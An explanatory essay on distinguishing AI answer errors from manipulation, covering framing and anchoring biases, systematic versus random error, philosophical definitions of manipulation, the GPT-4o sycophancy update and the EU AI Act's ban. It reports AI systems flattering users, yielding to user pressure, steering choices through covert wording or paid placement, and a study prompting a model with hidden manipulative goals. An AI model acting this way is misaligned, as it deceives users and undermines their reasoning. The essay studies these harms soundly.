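# Telling Mistakes from Manipulation When AI Answers Influence Decisions

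## How an AI answer can influence a decision

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to produce written answers. People consult them before choosing a medical treatment, responding to a legal claim or moving their savings, and the answer can change what they choose. Sometimes this happens because the answer is wrong. True statements can also change a decision if their selection or wording triggers a cognitive bias, which is a predictable way in which human judgement departs from what the evidence and the person's own goals support.

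Many of these influences are accidents with no pattern, but others repeatedly push many users towards the same option. This is called steering, whether or not anyone intended it. Structural manipulation is manipulation that recurs because of a system's training, its instructions or the financial interests behind it, though theories differ on whether manipulation also requires intent or concealment.

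A patient with lung cancer might ask an assistant whether to have surgery or radiation therapy. The medical literature on the question is enormous and the answer may be 300 words long, so the assistant has to select a few facts and leave out the rest. It also has to decide how to order and word them. For example, it has to express a survival rate as either the share of patients who live or the share who die. Often it then recommends one of the treatments. Each of these choices can make the answer favour one treatment, but making them isn't sinister, since nobody could write an answer without most of them.

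*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured two of these steps. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews, and another model labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the opening third of the source than to the middle third. The models were small or are now old (GPT-3.5-turbo was the best known), and the figures describe only the text. Alessa and colleagues assume that readers react to such changes, based on earlier psychology research.

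### The biases an answer can trigger

Six biases matter most for AI advice.

| Bias | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The pull of a number or idea met first on a later judgement | An answer opens with a lawyer's fee of £5,000, and a quote of £3,000 then looks cheap |
| Framing effect | A change of choice caused by describing the same facts in different words | "90 of 100 patients survive" reassures a patient whom "10 of 100 die" would put off |
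| Loss aversion | A stronger response to a loss than to a gain of the same size | A warning about losing £500 moves a saver more than the chance of gaining £500 |
| Deference to authority | Readiness to accept a claim because its source seems expert | A tenant drops a correct reading of the lease because the assistant writes like a lawyer |
| Confirmation bias | A preference for information that fits an existing belief | A user who already distrusts a drug takes only the side effects from a balanced answer |
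| Default effect | The tendency to keep whatever option applies if one does nothing | An assistant fills in a pension plan "unless you prefer another", and the user leaves it |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own correct judgement or other evidence.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) argued that people judge probabilities with a few mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes fail in predictable ways. It compared these shortcuts to judging distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which is reasonable but leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. Anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it, is similarly predictable. In the standard demonstration, a wheel of fortune stops at 65 or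 10 before people estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members are African countries. Those who see 65 estimate about 45%, and those who see 10 estimate about 25%, even though the wheel's number is obviously irrelevant.

The clearest evidence that framing affects decisions comes from a medical experiment. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes how people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. The other group read the same statistics as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the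 framing than clinic patients. Loss aversion may explain the effect, because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

Two descriptions that a person would recognise, on reflection, as the same problem should lead to the same choice, a principle that Tversky and Kahneman call invariance. If they lead to different choices, something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows which treatment is better. But this test works only if the descriptions are equivalent. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates framing with "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects", which report different things. A patient can improve and also have side effects, so someone who chooses differently after reading the second description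 may be responding to new information.

### The model's bias and the reader's

Research on "cognitive bias in LLMs" covers two separate phenomena: biases a model can show in its own choices and biases its answers can trigger in readers.

Tests for cognitive bias in a model treat it as the subject of a psychology experiment. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used pairs of prompts in which only one contains a cue meant to trigger the bias. In the test for anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what share of a budget the model would allocate to some purpose, and the other prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average responses, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the model's choice moved the way a biased person's would.

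That score is weak evidence about the second phenomenon. A model that picks the same treatment under either wording may still describe surgery to a patient in terms of its death rate. And a model whose estimate is skewed by an anchor may report the inflated figure in neutral prose. The reader then gets bad advice, but the wording hasn't triggered a bias.

Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and had them answer medical licensing questions before and after reading an AI analysis. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. But on average across the models, 2.81% of responses were harmful flips, meaning changes from a correct to an incorrect choice after reading an AI answer. When participants explained their changes, they most commonly described deferring to the AI as a reliable or expert source, in 58.9% of the coded explanations. Not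 all of this deference was necessarily bias. The larger models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, so a participant who was right less than half the time often did well to defer, although deference is a problem when it overrides a correct judgement.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose an assistant advises 100 patients who must choose between treatments A and B, and independent experts agree that A suits 50 of them and B suits the other 50. The experts' verdicts serve as reference answers, the standard against which to score the assistant. It gets 20 cases wrong. In 10 it recommends A where B was right, and in 10 it recommends B where A was right, so it still sends 50 patients to each treatment. This is random error: the mistakes favour no side and cancel out over many cases. (They cancel for the makers of A and B. The 20 patients still got the wrong advice.)

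A second assistant also gets 20 cases wrong, but 18 of its mistakes favour A and 2 favour B. It recommends A to 66 patients and B to 34. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as the first assistant's, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them. The second assistant's error is systematic because its mistakes mostly favour A. Over 10,000 patients, it would recommend A 1,600 more times than it should.

Errors in real AI summaries can be balanced or lean one way. In the Amazon reviews that Alessa and colleagues used, adding up the shifts they list shows that 8.1% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries were less favourable than the review and 7.9% were more favourable. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the figures were 23.8% and 10.7%, a clear tilt against the products. Errors that cancel out over a whole collection can still favour one side within part of it. GPT-3.5-turbo's most frequent changes turned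 positive and negative reviews neutral, so on balance its summaries would hurt well-liked products and help disliked ones.

The two kinds of error also occur together. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about medical treatments, supplying the same clinical trial abstracts each time. When they asked an identical question twice, the two answers agreed about the direction of the evidence in 76.2% of cases. When one question was positive ("Does X work for Y?") and the other negative ("Does X not work for Y?"), agreement fell to 72.0%. Only the 4.2-point difference is attributable to the slant. Without the repeated question, the full 28% disagreement would have looked like an effect of wording. An LLM judged the agreement, which adds some uncertainty. The measure also doesn't record whether positive questions drew more positive answers, so it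 establishes that wording affects the answers but not in which direction.

Human biases make a systematic slant in wording worse, because readers tend to react to a phrase like "10 of 100 die" in the same direction. An assistant that always uses that phrase can therefore consistently shift what people choose. If readers reacted haphazardly, their choices would be scattered instead.

### Where a systematic error can enter

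Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then finetune it on examples of instructions and good answers. A slant in the original text can survive finetuning. Itzhak and colleagues finetuned two open models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeated this with three random seeds, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same finetuning data. The models were small by current standards, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, and the scores measure the models' own choices, so extending the finding to what readers see requires a further assumption.

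Companies also train models on people's approval, collected as ratings or as choices between two answers. If people reward agreement more than accuracy, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Evidence is mixed on whether training on preferred answers generally makes presentation worse. Cheng and colleagues compared four open models before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used two simulated readers, one prompted to reason by the rules of probability and the other to show human biases. After the training, the gap in accuracy between the two readers shrank for three of the models and grew for the fourth. Simulated readers are a weak substitute for people, but the result is a reason not to assume in advance that such training makes presentation better or worse.

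The company that deploys a model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. A single instruction to mention the company's own fund first could slant every answer about savings. Tests of the underlying model without that prompt would not reveal the slant.

Many assistants also search for documents and write their answers from what they find. If those documents are mostly manufacturers' pages, a faithful summary can still favour the manufacturers. The user's phrasing may also matter, because a search for evidence that a drug fails can bring up different pages from a search for evidence that it works. Yun and colleagues held the documents fixed, so their 4.2-point figure does not include this effect.

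Finally, the wording of the question can influence the answer. In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) took questions with two possible answers and added a sentence in which the user leans towards one, such as "I think the answer is (B), but I'm curious to hear what you think." On 300 questions about whether a sports statement was plausible, that sentence lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 82% to 81.33%, a difference of two questions, and GPT-3.5's from 79.67% to 72.33%. On 144 yes-or-no questions about company earnings reports, the accuracy of Mistral, a small open model, fell from 74.62% to 51.94%. When the user leaned towards (A) instead, Mistral's accuracy on the same questions fell by only 2.44 points, which is within the margin of error, so the effect depended heavily on which option the user named. When the user claimed to have read supporting news,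 GPT-4's accuracy on the sports questions fell by 1.33 points.

All these models are old and GPT-4's losses were small, but newer results from Yun and colleagues suggest that better models still have the problem. Agreement fell in all eight of their models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. Loaded questions also make it hard to assign blame. The pressure starts with the user, and different users push in different directions, but a system that reliably gives way will confirm whatever each of them already believed.

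### Wrong answers and steering answers

Checking an answer for false statements does not show whether it steers users toward a particular choice. An assistant that misstates a filing deadline, too early for some users and too late for others, does harm but favours nobody. An answer can also steer someone without saying anything clearly false, as happened in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no other health issue. The AI analysis acknowledged that the patient reported hearing well but added that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss, and this hedged statement led the participant to abandon the correct answer.

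One such case could be an accident. But an assistant could always describe surgery by its death rate and radiation by its survival rate without saying anything false. The lung cancer experiment gives good reason to expect that more of its users would then choose radiation.

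## What separates a mistake from manipulation

An assistant that words its statistics this way steers its users towards radiation. It is harder to say whether it also manipulates them. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and most of their accounts describe a person who wants something from someone else, whereas a language model may not want anything.

People disagree about how to define manipulation, in part because they use the word for many different tactics. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) lists guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggerating the advantages of one option and making people doubt their own judgement. These tactics fall between rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. Definitions tend either to leave out some of these tactics or to include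 harmless behaviour, such as dressing up for a job interview.

### What the main accounts imply for a machine

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as saying that the target isn't aware of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. Framing effects fit this well, because a patient who reads a death rate notices the number but probably not the effect of the wording. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version of their definition that also requires the influence to be intentional. Under that version, a company that chose the wording to sway patients would be manipulating them, but a model that learned the wording from its training text would not.

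Concealment is a poor way of sorting AI systems. Carroll and colleagues point out that people understand so little about how these systems work that much of what the systems do may already count as covert. A user might not know how the model chose its words, how its developers trained it, or even that a model is involved, and it's unclear which of these gaps should matter.

There is also a good case that manipulation can happen in the open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses a father who tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees exactly what he is doing but cancels the trip anyway. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, influence stops being manipulation whenever the target sees through it. Whether a car salesman manipulates a buyer by appealing to her pride would then depend on how alert she is. Applied to AI,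 the view would let a company escape a charge of manipulation by printing a notice that wording can affect choices, even if the wording still affected them.

Klenk's own account replaces concealment with carelessness. A manipulator aims for a person to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person whatever reasons there are for doing so. The test concerns the method. A salesman may sincerely believe that the car suits the buyer and still manipulate her, if he would have used the same patter even though it showed her nothing about why the car suits her. The disregard need not be conscious. (In Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the term becomes "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested lazy people and many manipulators plan with great care.)

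This account applies to machines fairly easily, since a training process can be literally indifferent to reasons. If training rewards every answer that users approve of, an answer that wins approval through flattery earns the same reward as one that wins it through explanation. The account still requires someone or something with an aim, and Klenk leaves open whether an autonomous system can itself be the manipulator or is only a firm's tool. Someone testing a system usually only needs to ask what the firm was aiming for or what the training objective rewarded.

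Noggle (1996), whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone can therefore manipulate a patient with true statements, by leaving the patient with no false beliefs about surgery but thinking about almost nothing except dying on the operating table.

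The account is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear whose standard counts. In Noggle's original version, manipulation depends on whether the influencer regards the resulting state as faulty, which makes no sense for a model that has no view on that. Other philosophers ask whether the state is objectively faulty, and that question can be applied to a model's answers. But then somebody has to decide how much attention a 10% risk of early death deserves, and two sensible patients could disagree. The account also does not easily explain nagging and peer pressure, which can work on people whose beliefs and emotions are not faulty.

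### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that definitions of manipulation draw on and say how each might apply to a system without a human mind. They don't settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would increase its reward, or reduce its loss, in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a causal diagram of the system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. For example, the posts a recommender picks today can alter what a user likes and clicks on tomorrow, so a recommender rewarded for total clicks has an incentive to change what its users like. A system might never learn to act on such an incentive, and a chatbot can manipulate people without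 one, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

Intent seems the hardest element to define without referring to a mind. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as engaged in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". This functional definition makes no claim about consciousness, and they stress that it leaves designers responsible for what they build. They also review a proposal by Ashton that sets four conditions for intent: the system had alternatives, it can observe when the result occurs, it foresees that its action causes the result, and the result benefits it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour inferring intent from behaviour alone, because this separates a system that manipulates by chance from one that does so systematically.

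A tester can also change the situation and watch whether the system adapts. Suppose the tester tells the cancer assistant that a particular patient reacts to survival rates in the opposite way from most people. If the assistant changes its wording so that this patient still chooses radiation, it is reasonable to describe it as planning. If it keeps using the same phrase, it is more likely following a habit from training. One such test wouldn't prove much, and Carroll and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough to count as manipulation.

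They define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Someone who knows about the influence has been open to persuasion if they accept it and faces coercion if they don't. Under this definition the father's guilt trip can't count as manipulation, so this part of the dispute with Klenk remains open. Franklin and colleagues suggest treating covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes fails, which seems right.

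Judging whether an answer harmed someone requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of comparison is often arbitrary. A patient who consults an assistant might otherwise have asked a surgeon, read a leaflet or done nothing. The assistant could leave her worse off than the surgeon would have, but much better off than the leaflet would have.

### Harm to reasoning and harm to results

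Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) divide harm into two kinds in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to think a decision through, and they argue that manipulation always involves it. Manipulation causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the changed belief or behaviour is bad for the person. They note that the EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes. Either kind of harm can occur alone. An honest misreading of a scan can lead to the wrong operation without weakening anyone's reasoning, and flattery can weaken a user's reasoning about a plan that happens to work out.

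Nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India measured process harm and outcome harm separately. Participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but no techniques, and told it not to invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers counted manipulative cues in the conversations as a proxy for process harm, and used changes in participants' beliefs and actions as a proxy for outcome harm.

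How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a tester can't infer the effect on users by counting suspicious phrases in a system's answers. A tester also can't infer manipulation from a change of mind, because good arguments change people's minds too. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure persuasive efficacy. They kept the stakes low because deliberately causing serious harm to participants would be indefensible.

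### Whether unintended steering counts

The best reason to require intent is that "manipulation" is an accusation. People expect unplanned influences, such as the order of leaflets in a waiting room, to sway them a little. They don't expect somebody to have arranged the leaflets for that purpose, and they resent it when they find out. If the word covers both cases, it no longer distinguishes them. Klenk also doubts, in a footnote, that unintended hidden influence should count as manipulation.

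Carroll and colleagues give a more technical reason for including intent in the definition. Learning systems sometimes try actions more or less at random. One of these could be covert, harmful and in line with the system's incentives, yet the system might never repeat it. This would count as manipulation under a definition without intent, which seems too broad. The same worry applies to proposals that treat all influence as suspect, since software that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe.

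But requiring intent could excuse the systems that matter most. Suppose an assistant's choice of statistics pushes a million patients towards radiation. Their reasoning suffers just as much if nobody planned it. Since there is no accepted test for intent in a model, an accusation of manipulation would fail on a point nobody can check, and a company could strengthen its defence by not investigating. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, takes a middle position in which a manipulator needs only to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* instead requires that the influence not be accidental.

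The objection about random actions applies only to one-off events, so requiring the push to recur in one direction answers it without any claim about intent. The point about accusation is stronger, but it concerns what the people behind the system deserve and gives no reason to let the steering continue. So it makes sense to ask first whether a system steers people by weakening their reasoning, and to treat intent and knowledge as a separate question about responsibility.

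### Helpful nudges

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts what people choose without removing any options or changing their prices much. Some nudges only make information easier to understand. Others use a bias, as when a surgeon who thinks an operation is best quotes only its survival rate.

The accounts classify these cases differently. Klenk counts a well-meaning official as a manipulator if he sets a default because it works, without trying to show people why the option is good for them, although Klenk suspects that manipulation is often permissible. On an account like Noggle's, the surgeon's wording might be fine if it corrected a patient's exaggerated fear. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where changing the default on the form greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to switch from the default. One could call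 that a beneficial manipulation, or say that it does some harm by bypassing people's judgement.

Defenders of nudges often argue that some framing is unavoidable, for a surgeon as much as for an AI assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, an assistant has to use some wording, but its makers are still responsible for choosing the wording that sells more operations.

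### Five questions and four grades

The questions and grades below combine these accounts, but none of the philosophers or researchers above proposes them as a set. They are meant for practical use, so they work even if the dispute over the definition is never settled.

1. Does the error recur in one direction? One bad answer can't show this, and neither can a high error rate.
2. Does it work through a bias instead of reasons? One sign is that the effect shrinks when users see the same facts in another wording.
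3. Who gains? A pattern that increases somebody's income, or a system's reward in training, gives a tester a place to look for the cause. It doesn't prove that anyone arranged it.
4. Would users object if someone told them how the answer was influencing them? Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what influence they want beforehand and whether they approve of a change afterwards.
5. Did anyone responsible know about the pattern and leave it in place?

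Users' answers can be unreliable because people tend to agree with whatever a questioner suggests, and someone the system has already persuaded may approve of the result for that reason. It helps to also ask people who haven't used the system. The question should be about the method of influence, because people object to being wrong whether or not they were manipulated.

| Grade | What puts an error there | What should follow |
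|---|---|---|
| Isolated mistake | The errors show no repeated direction | Correct the answer and estimate how often such errors occur |
| Unintended systematic error | The errors favour one side, but nobody responsible knew | Find the cause and remove it |
| Known and tolerated error | Somebody responsible knew and left the pattern in place | Justify it openly to users, or fix it |
| Designed steering | Somebody set up the push in order to move people's choices | Disclose and justify it, or remove it |

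An error's grade depends on whether it recurs and whether the people responsible know about it. Whether the word "manipulation" fits depends mostly on whether the push works through a bias and whether users would object to it. The grade doesn't measure harm, since an isolated mistake can kill someone and designed steering can be benign, as when users ask for reminders to take prescribed medicine. The grade can also change over time, as when a manager reads test results showing an unintended error and does nothing, which makes it a tolerated one.

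### When an error is acceptable

Every adviser makes errors, and errors that mostly go one way aren't always a sign of wrongdoing. Errors are acceptable if their rate in each direction is known, they lean toward the side that harms the user less, and someone corrects them after finding that either of these conditions no longer holds.

The direction of an error matters because two opposite mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose that missing an emergency is 99 times as bad for a patient as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Sending the patient in then makes sense whenever the chance of an emergency, p, is above 1%, because that is when 99p > 1 − p. Patients with a 3% chance should go, even though 97 of every 100 won't have needed to. A tool that follows this rule looks terrible if it is judged by the number of unnecessary referrals, although it does what its users would want.

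The threshold for advising someone to see a doctor must reflect how much an unnecessary visit would harm that person compared with missing a necessary one. A hospital that earns money from each visit would weigh the two errors differently, and so would an insurer that pays for it. Patients also differ, since a trip that takes one person an hour may lose another a day's wages. Developers who set a single threshold for everyone should at least tell users that the tool leans towards caution, so that they can allow for it.

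### An invented dose and a cautious triage tool

Suppose a parent asks about a child's medicine and an assistant gives a dose that appears in no medical source. If a tester asks many similar questions and the invented doses are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, this is an isolated mistake that nobody planned or gains from. It may still be the most dangerous error discussed here, because the parent could act on it within minutes. If the invented doses are nearly always too high, the assistant has an unintended systematic error, and its developers should look for a cause such as adult doses in the training text.

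The tone of the answer needs a separate check. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and Carroll and colleagues mention that training may reward this because confident wording may lead raters to approve incorrect answers. The confident tone could then be systematic even if the wrong dose was a random error. It would influence parents through their deference to authority, and most would object if they knew that the assistant sounded equally sure about doses it had made up.

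An over-cautious triage tool, which tells people how urgently they need care, shows the opposite pattern. Its errors clearly recur in one direction, since it sends too many healthy people to hospital. If its makers measured this and accepted it to avoid missing emergencies, it is a known and tolerated error, and a defensible one so long as they weigh false alarms against missed emergencies much as patients would. If a clinic made the tool more cautious to fill its appointments, the extra visits would be the purpose, and the same advice would be designed steering. Testing the tool's answers alone might not distinguish the two cases.

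### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April.

OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

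The error clearly recurred in one direction. It pushed each user further towards what they already thought or felt, rather than pushing all users towards the same product or treatment. It worked through confirmation bias and the pleasure of approval. The most direct gain was the reward that agreeable answers earned during training. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the system had an incentive, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the model planned anything. Klenk's concept of indifference fits the ratings well, because a thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone but not why.

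The small group who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it largely for that reason. Users might still have objected, because enjoying an answer doesn't mean agreeing to flattery that they may have mistaken for an honest opinion. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

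The GPT-4o case is hard to judge because OpenAI had some warning. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the launch, which it later described as the wrong call. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec has a section against sycophancy, so OpenAI probably did not intend the behaviour, but it also had less excuse for not testing for it.

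On this evidence, the update was an unintended systematic error, though close to being a tolerated one. OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing it quickly. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started the full reversal the next day. If it had kept the update because the ratings were good, the same answers would belong in a worse grade.

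Almost all of this comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in the episode looking like an accident. Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompts from before and after the reversal and found changes that could explain the flattery. His comparison can't settle the cause, because OpenAI says it changed the prompt as an emergency fix, so the two versions would differ whether or not the prompt caused the flattery. An outside tester would need to run the old model with the new prompt and the new model with the old one.

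### An undisclosed sponsored recommendation

Suppose a bank pays the company behind an assistant, and the company instructs the assistant to recommend the bank's savings account first. Users see the recommendation but aren't told about the payment. This is designed steering because the assistant repeatedly favors the account, the bank and the company benefit, and someone wrote the instruction to influence users' choices.

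Every statement about the account could be true, and it may be the best one available for some savers. But users mistakenly believe the assistant judged it the best option, when it is listed first because of a payment. This is hidden influence as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe it, and it leaves users with the kind of false belief that Noggle's theory covers. It also meets Klenk's test if the company would have placed the account first regardless of the reasons for choosing it.

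Disclosure would correct users' false belief about the payment, and some would then discount the advice or look elsewhere. It wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage of appearing first. If savers who have read the notice still choose the bank's account more often than they would from a neutral list, the steering has continued despite the disclosure.

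## What the law requires to be proved

A company that hides such a payment may be breaking the law, but what a regulator has to prove depends on which law it uses. The EU's 2024 AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. General consumer law in the EU and the United States is usually easier to enforce against a hidden payment. None of these laws requires proof that anyone meant to manipulate.

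### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) covers companies that put an AI system on the EU market as well as those that use one, so it can apply both to an assistant's developer and to a bank that deploys it. A breach requires all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
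- They do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- Someone therefore takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, from February 2025, gives the fullest official interpretation of these conditions. The guidelines aren't binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

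Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, work outside a person's awareness. The European Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, and deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

The Commission doesn't read "purposefully" as requiring intent. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training text, as the Commission notes, citing Carroll and colleagues, or because human raters approve of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate.

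Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided that the developer has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell whether behaviour is incidental. A push in the same direction across thousands of answers would be hard to call incidental, so a test for systematic error could be useful evidence.

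The European Commission similarly says that invented facts may not count as deception, particularly if the developer has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. This is unlikely to cover an assistant that makes up a medicine dose for a child, but a regulator would still have to prove the law's other conditions.

### Effect, distortion and harm

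A system meets the second condition if it is intended to distort behaviour or has that effect. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits. If it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies even though the maker did not intend this. What the maker could have foreseen and what it did to prevent the harm still matter, so a company that knowingly tolerates a dangerous pattern has a weak defence.

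Concealment isn't necessary either, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. A company therefore can't rely on a printed notice if the AI's wording still overwhelms users' judgement.

A distortion has to be substantial. The European Commission takes much of its test from consumer law and considers how an average member of the affected group would react. If a system tailors its influence to each user, a regulator can look at particular individuals instead. The regulator needs evidence that the technique was likely to change people's minds, but doesn't have to show that it changed anyone's. An experiment in which people choose differently after reading neutral wording would be good evidence, and much stronger than a count of suspicious phrases.

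The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises or temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count.

Harm spread over many people is harder to classify. The Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but it also writes that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". Together, these statements suggest that a large number of victims can make a serious harm worse, but that trivial losses to many people don't add up to a significant harm. Small harms to the same person might add up, because Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions harms that accumulate over time.

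### Vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't need to prove that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's reason is that these people may already be less able to make one.

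Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness doesn't, although Article 5(1)(a) may protect lonely people. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes.

A system that accidentally disadvantages poor people because its training data is biased doesn't automatically exploit them. But the Commission takes a different view if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is reasonably likely and fails to act. In such cases, what the company knew and whether it acted can therefore decide whether it has broken the law.

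### Lawful persuasion and enforcement

The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as being open about its aims and giving people accurate information to weigh, though it may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Subliminal techniques may also be allowed with consent, as when a language-learning app is open about using them and its users freely agree. Under *Recital 29*, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as those in advertising, aren't harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with the applicable law, which includes consumer law.

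The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. These are the Act's heaviest fines, and the Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly for that reason.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement only began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission's AI Office handles assistants from companies that also developed the underlying model and assistants built into the largest platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most of the rest. That would normally include a bank's assistant running on another company's model.

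A search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no decision enforcing either ban. The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but its requests to model developers concerned safety, security, copyright and training data. The amount of proof a regulator would need in a manipulation case is therefore still open to interpretation.

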